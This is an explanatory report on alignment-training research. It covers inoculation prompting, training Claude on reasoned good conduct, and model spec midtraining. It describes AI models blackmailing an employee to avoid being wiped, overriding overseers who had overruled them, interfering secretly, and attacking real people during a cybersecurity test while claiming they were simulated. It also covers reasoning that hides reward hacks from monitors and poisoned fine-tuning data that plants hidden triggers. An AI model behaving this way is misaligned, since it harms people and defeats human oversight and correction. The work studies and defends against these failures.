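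Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied what effective triggers have in common. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" line, then tested them with other instructions. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% with the original line. The higher rate partly reflects obedience, since the line asks for malice, but requests for risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate.

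For each instruction, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state during training. The more similar the two states were, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model. Similarity in wording between the instruction and the inoculation line gave a correlation of only 0.67. In a version of the capital-letters test, internal similarity still predicted the behaviour well (0.90), but similarity in wording did not (−0.24). These are correlations in one family of models, and they don't show that the internal state causes the behaviour. Developers who know what was in the training data could still use the comparison to search for triggers, but it can't be made from the finished model's answers alone.

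Ordinary words are close in meaning to many others, so O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried a made-up word as a potentially safer label for the bad context. Before fine-tuning, they trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in a specially named quarantine mode but behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice labelled with that name. Without the label, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same labels but no explanatory documents. However, similar prompts still brought the behaviour back, the benefit was unreliable in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting did as well or better.

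According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and has begun using it to train Claude. That training used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which included reasoning, and both features had helped in the smaller experiments. But Anthropic didn't test the model with the inoculation line present, so its results couldn't show whether the line had become a trigger.

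Giving an innocent reason for the insecure code kept GPT-4.1 from misbehaving broadly, but usually by tying the misbehaviour to situations that resemble the training. Such a model can pass every standard test and still misbehave for a real teacher preparing a class. Even the 0% for GPT-4.1's own code comes from only eight questions and one kind of classroom wrapper, so many other prompts that could trigger misbehaviour remain untested.

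## Claude models trained on explanations of good conduct

In the insecure-code experiments, bad conduct spread from a narrow set of examples to unrelated questions. Anthropic wants good conduct to spread in the same way, from training examples to situations they don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training Claude to do this, and concluded that examples of good conduct work much better when they come with explanations. In all of this training, the reasons are stated, and Claude either learns to write them or reads them in documents. None of it requires Claude to infer a hidden goal or attribute mental states.

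### The blackmail test

The comparison uses a test for what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model with the freedom to act works against the people it serves, for example to protect itself or its goal. In one version, the model handles email at a fictional organisation, with instructions to serve American interests. It reads that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, because the new leadership has other priorities. It also learns from other emails that Kyle is having an affair. The model can accept the wipe, object openly, or threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

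In 2025, models from across the industry, including Claude, sometimes chose blackmail, and they often gave reasons for it. One model wrote that the threat was an "ethical gray area" but made it anyway, because it could no longer serve its goal if it were wiped. So these models could already explain their conduct, but their explanations were bad.

Two similar tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call tests like these honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave.

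### Why Claude 4 failed

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chats without tools. That was enough when people mostly used models to chat, but it taught Claude little about how to behave as an agent with access to a company's email.

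In such a situation, they argue, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. That text includes a lot of science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. Claude treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in that kind of story would. The failure resembles that of a driving model trained to copy humans, which drifts towards the kerb and has no examples of how to get back, except that a language model has many older habits to fall back on.

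One experiment supports this account fairly directly. In a sabotage test set in cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved often when the scenario called the AI "Claude", and considerably more often when it gave the AI a randomly chosen name. The safety training had apparently become attached to a character called Claude, so it had less effect under a different name.

The rest of the evidence is less direct. Better safety data and better stories about AI both reduced misconduct, as one would expect if there had been a gap, but they could have done so even if the misconduct had another cause. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that misconduct kept falling during further reinforcement learning, so they doubt that reinforcement learning caused it. But the runs they describe used exercises aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about whether training for other skills, such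 as coding, contributed to the original problem.

### Good choices with and without reasons

To reduce misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. For training, they kept about 10,000 transcripts in which another model judged that the assistant had resisted the temptation. Average misconduct across the three honeypot tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

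This should have been an easy case for copying, because the model had thousands of demonstrations of the right choice in situations close to the one being tested. Selecting replies with the model that Anthropic normally used to score answers in training worked even less well, probably because that model was also bad at judging how an agent should behave.

Next, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt when generating the assistant's replies. In the most effective version, they told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted this instruction before training, so Sonnet 4 trained on ordinary prompts followed by more thoughtful replies. As before, they kept only replies in which the assistant resisted the tempting option. The new replies were more likely to discuss the ethics of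 that option instead of ignoring it. Training on them cut misconduct to about 3%, and training on a larger set of the same kind cut it to about 1%.

The third dataset was very different. In it, a user facing a dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant discusses the problem but takes no action itself. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network. The rule was introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers have begun to exploit the delay. The architect asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to name a number, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It then suggests finding out why the earlier response went wrong, speeding up approvals, and letting software act alone only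 where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

| Training data | Tokens | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good choices in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Good choices with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures than the honeypots.

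A low score on the honeypots alone can be misleading, because training a model on scenarios like the test can lower its score while leaving most of the misbehaviour in place. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The advice data differs from the test more in form than in substance. To create it, the researchers first described the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests, and asked for relevant principles. The blackmail scenario and the power grid transcript both raise the question of whether a worthwhile goal justifies weakening human control. It is impressive that Sonnet 4 carried a principle over from giving advice to taking action, but the researchers had chosen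 that principle with this failure in mind.

### How Anthropic wrote the advice

Kutasov and colleagues used Claude for most of the work, in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values, into sections.
2. For each section, invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high.
3. Draft the user's message and the accompanying instructions.
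4. Review the draft and rewrite it, for example to make the user sound more like a real person.
5. Generate a reply, with an added instruction encouraging the assistant to follow the constitution.
6. Review the whole exchange next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the reply to fit that section as closely as possible.

They then left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Without step 4, the misconduct rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full method's result. Without step 6, the final rewrite, it was 19%, so almost all of the benefit depended on that step.

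Sonnet 4 wrote these replies and was then trained on them, so it could already produce the better replies when given the right section of the constitution. Training made it behave more like this without the document, whereas the improvement in the story of Mary and the mouldy crisps depended on a reminder in the prompt.

### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues sum up these results by saying that "the reasons matter more than the actions". The experiments support a weaker claim, that replies containing careful ethical reasoning make better training data than replies that only avoid the bad choice. The two kinds of reply also differed in other ways, any of which could have contributed to the better results.

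The honeypot replies illustrate the difficulty. In one from the plain set, an AI that inspects damaged boats refuses to sabotage a rival system and briefly explains that doing so would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. In a reply from the improved set, the assistant discusses its obligations at greater length, but it also decides to document the situation openly, say that the criteria for judging it are flawed, and raise the matter through the proper channels. A model that copied the improved replies without learning anything from the explanations would still pick up a better way of handling the dilemma.

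The result of leaving out step 6, the final rewrite, is another problem for the strong claim. Training on the unrewritten replies barely improved on no extra training. Those replies presumably contained plenty of reasons, since advice on a dilemma normally does, so including reasons can't have been enough. The rewrite may have supplied better reasons, better recommendations or both.

Two other changes to training improved Claude's conduct without adding any reasons. In one, the researchers placed an instruction to stop at nothing before highly ethical replies, and misconduct fell by more than it would have without the instruction. The instruction made the good replies more surprising, which is the reverse of inoculation prompting, where an instruction makes bad examples less surprising.

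The other finding comes from reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues took chat exercises that tested whether Claude would refuse harmful requests, and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The requests stayed the same and the tools were no use for answering them, but Claude's honeypot scores improved somewhat faster. Merely seeing tools during safety training seems to have helped Claude apply that training when it had tools to use.

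To isolate the effect of the reasons, an experiment would have to keep the examples fixed and vary only the explanation, as work on model spec midtraining does. Kutasov and colleagues also call for other laboratories to replicate their results, because they developed their methods around Anthropic's training systems and constitution.

It is also unclear whether Claude acts on the explanations it has learned to give. None of these datasets includes extended thinking, so they contain only the explanations that a user sees. In the blackmail test, a model trained on the advice listed five options, called blackmail a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted the wipe. The explanation may have led to the choice, or training may have changed the two separately. Editing the explanation and checking whether the choice changes, as the KAIST researchers did with driving models, would help distinguish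 these possibilities.

### Documents and stories about Claude

If Claude learned how AI characters behave from pretraining, training it on more text of the same kind might change what it learned. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes large numbers of documents that resemble pretraining text, and developers train a base model on them before it learns to chat. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the constitution, which explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to have "and the reasons why". This stage therefore trains Claude on text about reasons rather than on giving reasons itself.

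To get variety, the researchers had Claude list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divide these into several thousand subtypes. Claude then drafted the documents, rewrote them and scored them for consistency with the constitution. Some were deliberately neutral about the constitution or critical of it. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary internet text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in an essay on their country's constitution.

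The researchers also turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the document's content. Claude learned the constitution's contents better from the original documents than from the chats and made up less, although the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. This may be because a model learns most of its facts from documents, while a chat about unfamiliar facts could teach it that the assistant is a character who makes things up.

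Training on over 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The starting rates are much higher than the earlier 22% because they cover only blackmail and because these models had received only light chat training after the documents.

The stories showed AI characters behaving well, and often narrated the characters' thoughts as they decided what to do. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations in which the characters set boundaries, stayed calm and didn't criticise themselves too harshly. None were specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues hoped the narration would convey the reasons behind good conduct, but acknowledge that any stories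 about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

The researchers found that models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less, which suggests they had not just learned to recite it. But these models had trained on different amounts of text. More training could have improved recall and conduct separately, so the correlation is only modest evidence that one led to the other.

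The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, which suggests that they hadn't fully adopted the values. The difference remained after training on high-quality replies about Claude's values, and Opus 4.5 showed it too. A model can apparently learn what Claude is supposed to believe without fully taking on the role, which fits the earlier finding that Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name.

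The unreliable benefits of a similar technique, O'Brien and colleagues' documents about a quarantine mode, give some further reason for caution.

### Whether the effect survives reinforcement learning

Training on documents and supervised examples comes early in a model's development, and later reinforcement learning could undo its effects. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model class. One had only generic training on chats and tool use. The other three had also trained on the constitution documents, followed by the generic data in one version, high-quality examples of harmless conduct in another, and answers to questions about Claude's values in the third.

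The benefits of the documents and the high-quality examples persisted through reinforcement learning, and the researchers report that the methods reinforced each other. However, the reinforcement learning used only exercises that target harmlessness, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the earlier training. A harder test would reward the model for completing tasks where cheating sometimes earns more reward. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in that setting.

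### How later Claude models behaved

Anthropic used these methods in every model it released from Opus 4.5 through at least May 2026, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original honeypots. Anthropic made many other changes to its training over the same period, so the score doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The project lead has overruled the agent, but the agent can still change the code. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and counted how often each model interfered without permission.

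| Model | Interfered and told the team | Interfered in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 |

The Claude models were open about what they did, in line with the constitution, but most of them regularly overrode the people in charge. GPT-5.5 behaved much the same way, so such interference evidently doesn't require Anthropic's training, which encourages a model to act on ethical reasons. The numbers also can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario by trying it on a few of them, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

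A more serious failure occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security test on Claude Mythos 5. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left it with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

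Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. While attacking, it often argued, invalidly, that its targets were part of the simulation. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree. These results show that a model's ability to give the right reason is weak evidence about how it will act. They don't show what Mythos 5 would have done without training on explanations.

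After this and other incidents in security tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September.

In November, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less likely in controlled tests to escape from sandboxes, environments meant to limit what a model can reach (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI had disagreed in October about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

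### When the model suspects a test

Every result in this comparison comes from an artificial situation, and a model that recognises this may behave better than it would in real use. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 can't have read about the blackmail test, because Anthropic published it after their pretraining. They might still have noticed that an inbox containing both a plan to wipe the model and evidence of an affair looks contrived. Training on ethical dilemmas could make this more likely if it teaches a model to see such an inbox as an ethics test instead of a thriller. The training could then reduce blackmail in the test without necessarily reducing it elsewhere.

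Newer models are much more alert to the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it, but cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) highlights a more worrying figure from Anthropic's own assessment of the model. Researchers used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored the results. In 43% of transcripts, the scores indicated that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

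Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs, a figure from a real test, and misbehaves in 3% of runs, a figure invented for illustration. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, it must misbehave in three out of four of the remaining runs. If its suspicions make no difference, it misbehaves in 3% of runs either way. The overall rate is the same in both cases, but the model would be far more dangerous in real use in the first case.

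Suspecting that it is being tested doesn't always improve a model's conduct. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had convinced itself that they were simulated. Claude's constitution asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and a model that followed that principle would have left these people alone in either case.

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic reports how often suspicion affects Mythos 5.2's choices, but not in which direction or by how much. Lynch and colleagues did make a comparison of this kind for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the laboratory scenario. It secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, which is too few runs to tell whether suspicion mattered.

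## Identical examples, different explanations

The training replies that most improved Claude's conduct contained more ethical reasoning, but they often recommended better actions too, so Anthropic's comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) kept the examples of conduct the same and changed only the explanation.

A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave and often why. In model spec midtraining, developers first train a model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec, then fine-tune it on example conversations that follow the spec. The model learns from stated reasons rather than by inferring a hidden goal or attributing mental states to anyone.

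### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Suppose a model trains on chats in which the assistant says it prefers cream cheese to Brie. This could reflect a general preference for cheap, widely available things, a fondness for American culture, or a taste in cheese unrelated to its other preferences. More chats of the same kind wouldn't settle which of these the model should learn.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by American culture. They trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. None of these topics appeared in the cheese chats.

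The chats were identical, so they can't explain the difference. But documents about affordability might make a model value affordability even without the cheese chats. Li and colleagues therefore trained other copies on the documents and general instruction-following, but not on the cheese chats. These copies showed the intended values less strongly, so the cheese chats apparently reinforced whichever value the documents had connected them with.

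Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to reproduce this on six models. They measured whether documents and cheese chats do more together than their separate effects would predict:

I = T(documents, cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Here, T is how strongly a model shows the value in question. Suppose a model chooses the cheaper item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 52% with only the cheese chats and 60% with only the documents. If the two effects added up, a model with both kinds of training would score 62%. If it scores 70% instead, I is 8 percentage points, or 0.08.

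| Model | I for affordability | I for America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160* |
| Gemma | 0.115* | 0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199* | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084* | 0.062* |

An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Seven of the twelve results qualify, one of them only just. Llama showed the largest effect for America and none for affordability. Baines and colleagues found much stronger evidence that the documents alone shift a model's values.

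They ran each condition once, compared with four times in the original study, and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. Their results suggest that explanations don't reliably change what a small model learns from examples about cheese, but they don't overturn the original finding.

### A few examples that point the other way

A larger experiment by Baines and colleagues produced a much clearer effect. Models had to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented sea region. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that gives priority to crews that have had less work and has no rule about cost. Another set described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit. The researchers trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, each on 190 million tokens from one set. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples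 in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew.

When the two aims later conflicted, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit copy chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time. As with the cheese, the examples fitted both aims, and the documents determined which one the model pursued.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite aim. The charter copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit copy chose the most profitable crew 46% of the time. So few replacements could have this effect because they were the only examples that indicated which aim was right, and they contradicted the documents.

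The charter copy still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

### Accepting replacement

Li and colleagues also tried their method on the agentic misalignment test, where an email agent facing replacement can resort to blackmail or other harm. The spec they wrote for this test explains how fear of termination can undermine good judgement, and why a model that knows only part of the situation should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist thought about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

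Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer. The test is very different, since the agent uses tools, works through a long series of emails and has to notice the threat for itself. To behave well, it must also accept its own replacement. The table shows average rates of misconduct.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
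| Documents, then conversations with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an existing method. The last two rows use the same kind of conversations, so the difference between them comes from adding the documents.

Baines and colleagues re-tested the released models and measured misconduct rates of 67%, 48% and 3% for Qwen2.5, and 51%, 14% and 11% for Qwen3. The documents clearly made a large difference to Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the conversations produced most of the reduction, and in the re-test the documents lowered misconduct by only about three more points.

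The documents also reduced the number of conversations the models needed. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same rate of misconduct. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations contained no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These comparisons exclude the text of the documents.

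When Qwen3 trained on the largest sets of conversations with written reasoning, its misconduct was near zero with or without the documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may add little to a model already trained extensively in reasoning. A harder test could show whether any difference remains.

Contrary examples weakened this result as well. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the conversations with ones that violated the spec, Qwen2.5's misconduct rose from 6% to 31%. With the same replacement but without the documents, it reached 65%. The documents therefore gave the model some protection, but with 20% contrary examples its misconduct returned to the original model's rate of 67%. Qwen3 didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the conversations were contrary.

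Unlike the cheese test, the safety test had no control set of documents on the same subject with a different message. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* shows why that control matters. OpenAI trained one model on about 340 million tokens of synthetic stories and articles in which AI systems behave well, and another on a similar amount in which they behave badly. After reasoning training, the two models scored about the same on most chat tests, and at least as well as a model trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by drawing the model's attention to alignment, whatever conduct they described. On a blackmail test, however, the model trained on examples of good conduct did better than the one trained on bad conduct.

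In OpenAI's tests of agents, neither set of documents made a significant difference on average. But those documents depicted fictional AI systems making choices and didn't explain a spec. Li and colleagues also designed their documents to give meaning to examples of good conduct, whereas OpenAI left out the safety training that would have supplied such examples.

The timing of the documents may matter too. The cheese models were trained on them before learning to be chat assistants, but the Qwen models in the safety test were already finished models. In the online discussion of *Model spec midtraining*, a reader worried that a model with a sense of its own identity might conclude that its developers wanted it to display certain traits and play along. One of the researchers replied that they had used finished models to test whether the method would help models already in production, and that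 training on the documents normally comes earlier. The researcher accepted that a capable model might still work out later that the documents were synthetic. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that such a model could come to mistrust its developers.

### Rules with reasons and rules with more rules

The documents in the safety test covered both what to do and why. To find out what the reasons contribute, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values and motives behind each rule, and the third broke each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. The researchers gave the Qwen models the same amount of training on each.

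Models trained on either of the longer specs behaved better than those trained on the bare rules. They also showed less of what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. For example, suppose an agent has a rule to protect the company from security risks. If it learns that an employee plans to replace it with a system it considers less secure, it might leak the employee's private messages and cite the rule as justification.

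| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

An explanation probably helps because it gives the rule's purpose. If an agent has learned that the security rule exists to keep people in charge of the company's systems, it will find it harder to cite the rule as grounds for overriding those people. A subrule against leaking private messages would block this excuse but leave the agent free to find another. However, Li and colleagues identified policy misuse by reading the models' written reasoning, so they would have missed any model that misused a rule without writing down how.

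Companies already disagree about how much to rely on rules. According to Li and colleagues, this disagreement explains some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution, which puts more weight on judgement. People who favour judgement argue that if a model understands a rule's purpose, it can work out what to do where no rule applies. Those who favour detailed rules argue that they cover more situations explicitly, while broad values can be too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations. It is also easier to check whether a model followed a specific rule than whether it showed good judgement.

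The comparison of specs gives this case some support, since subrules improved conduct without any explanation. But the comparison covers only five rules, two related models and one family of tests. None of the specs combined explanations with subrules, though a developer could use both.

The shipping experiment also suggests that models need examples of rules being applied. The documents covered all seven clauses of its charter, but in one version the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The models learned those five perfectly, with or without the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

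They found something similar with an invented programming language. While training on examples that used four of its rules, models became less likely to apply four other rules that they had only read about.

These are demanding tests of whether explanations generalise, because many of the rules are arbitrary. Someone who understood that the charter was meant to share work fairly still couldn't deduce that the last tie-breaker is a crew's registry rank. A rule against blackmail is much easier to deduce from a general concern for other people. But a developer who needs a model to follow an arbitrary rule, such as a legal reporting deadline, would be unwise to rely on a description of it.

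### When training changes the written reasoning

Training on written reasoning worked well for Qwen3, but developers also use a model's reasoning to check what it is doing. If training shapes that reasoning directly, the model may learn to write reasoning that its developers like.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this happened at Google. In one reinforcement learning run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, even though terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, which might have looked like progress. The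 share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the number not mentioned in the written reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46, so a monitor that relied on that reasoning could have missed about four times as many.

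In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and not writing about it does not hurt its performance on the task. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

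Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good reasoning works differently, because it gives the model reasoning to imitate and doesn't punish it for admitting to a shortcut. Google's figures therefore don't show that the Qwen models learned to hide anything. A related risk is that once a model has learned to write principled reasoning, it may do so regardless of what it is about to do, just as the driving models could write a sensible explanation that had little effect on their path.

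Teaching the reasons through documents might avoid this, because the developer doesn't have to train the model's own reasoning. The developer trains the model on documents about the spec, then on conversations that contain only the final replies. On both Qwen models, this combination led to less misconduct than training on conversations with written reasoning but no documents. Li and colleagues say it "might be relevant" to keeping a model's reasoning useful for monitoring. Their lowest misconduct rates, 5% and 7%, came from models trained on both the documents and written reasoning, so a developer who didn't want to train the reasoning would have to accept a somewhat higher rate.

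Documents could also affect the reasoning indirectly. OpenAI notes that making alignment more prominent in a model's training might make the model harder to monitor, and lists this as a question for future work. Baines and colleagues saw a warning sign when they trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on the shipping task. After reading about the charter, the model often used its ideas to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, then chose the profitable crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. The conflict was visible in the text, but a monitor that only checked whether the model had considered the charter would not have flagged it.

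A direct test would train copies of a model on documents, written reasoning, both or neither, then give them all the same opportunities to cheat. The researchers would identify cheating from each copy's actions and count how often the copy mentioned it. If training on documents keeps the reasoning informative, the copy trained only on documents should cheat less than the copy trained on neither, and should mention as large a share of its remaining cheating.

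## Manipulating a copier and manipulating a reason-seeker

In the shipping experiment, changing 2% of a model's examples undid most of what it had learned from documents about its charter. Baines and colleagues did this to test the training, but anyone who can slip examples into a developer's data could do the same to manipulate a model. A manipulator without that access can still stage behaviour for a system that infers goals, or offer false reasons to a system that acts on reasons. The learner can also influence the people teaching it.

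### Corrupt examples

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes that each called for a poisonous ingredient. The other 80% were harmless and contained no fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness.

The researchers then gave the questions a nautical theme, without asking for recipes. Asking how to make quick money in the maritime industry produced misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, asking which historical figures to invite to a seafood dinner 1.4%, and complaining of boredom on a fishing trip 8.7%.

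Mixing helpful chats into insecure-code training data, like inoculation prompting, confined the bad behaviour to situations resembling the bad examples. When insecure code made up 20% of the data and helpful chats made up the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of plain questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

Policies that control movement are vulnerable too. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack that adds a trigger to the clone's training observations but leaves the demonstrated actions correct. The clone learns to rely on the trigger, as the driving network relied on the brake light, but an attacker can choose when the trigger appears.

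It isn't obvious that a system inferring goals would have resisted the poisoned recipes. Suppose it assumes the cook is noisily rational, with β = 1, and classifies recipes only as safe or poisonous. From four safe recipes for every poisonous one, it infers that the cook values a safe recipe log 4, or about 1.4, points more than a poisonous one, and it treats the poisonous recipes as mistakes. If it then writes whichever kind scores higher, it writes only safe recipes.

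But suppose its reward function can also depend on whether a dish contains fish. The same recipes now fit a cook who never makes a mistake and wants to poison people who eat fish. A system that adopted this goal might look for better ways to achieve it than any in the recipes.

The cruder system isn't safer in general, because it also treats legitimate exceptions as mistakes. If a fifth of the recipes left out nuts because they were for guests with allergies, the system would add the nuts back.

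Nobody appears to have run the recipe experiment on a system that infers goals. The closest direct comparison is in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021), which trained a behavioural clone and two methods related to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on mixtures of good and adversarial demonstrations. The demonstrations covered two simple control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a jointed arm. All three learners got worse as the share of adversarial demonstrations grew, so this small test gives no sign that inferring goals protects a learner.

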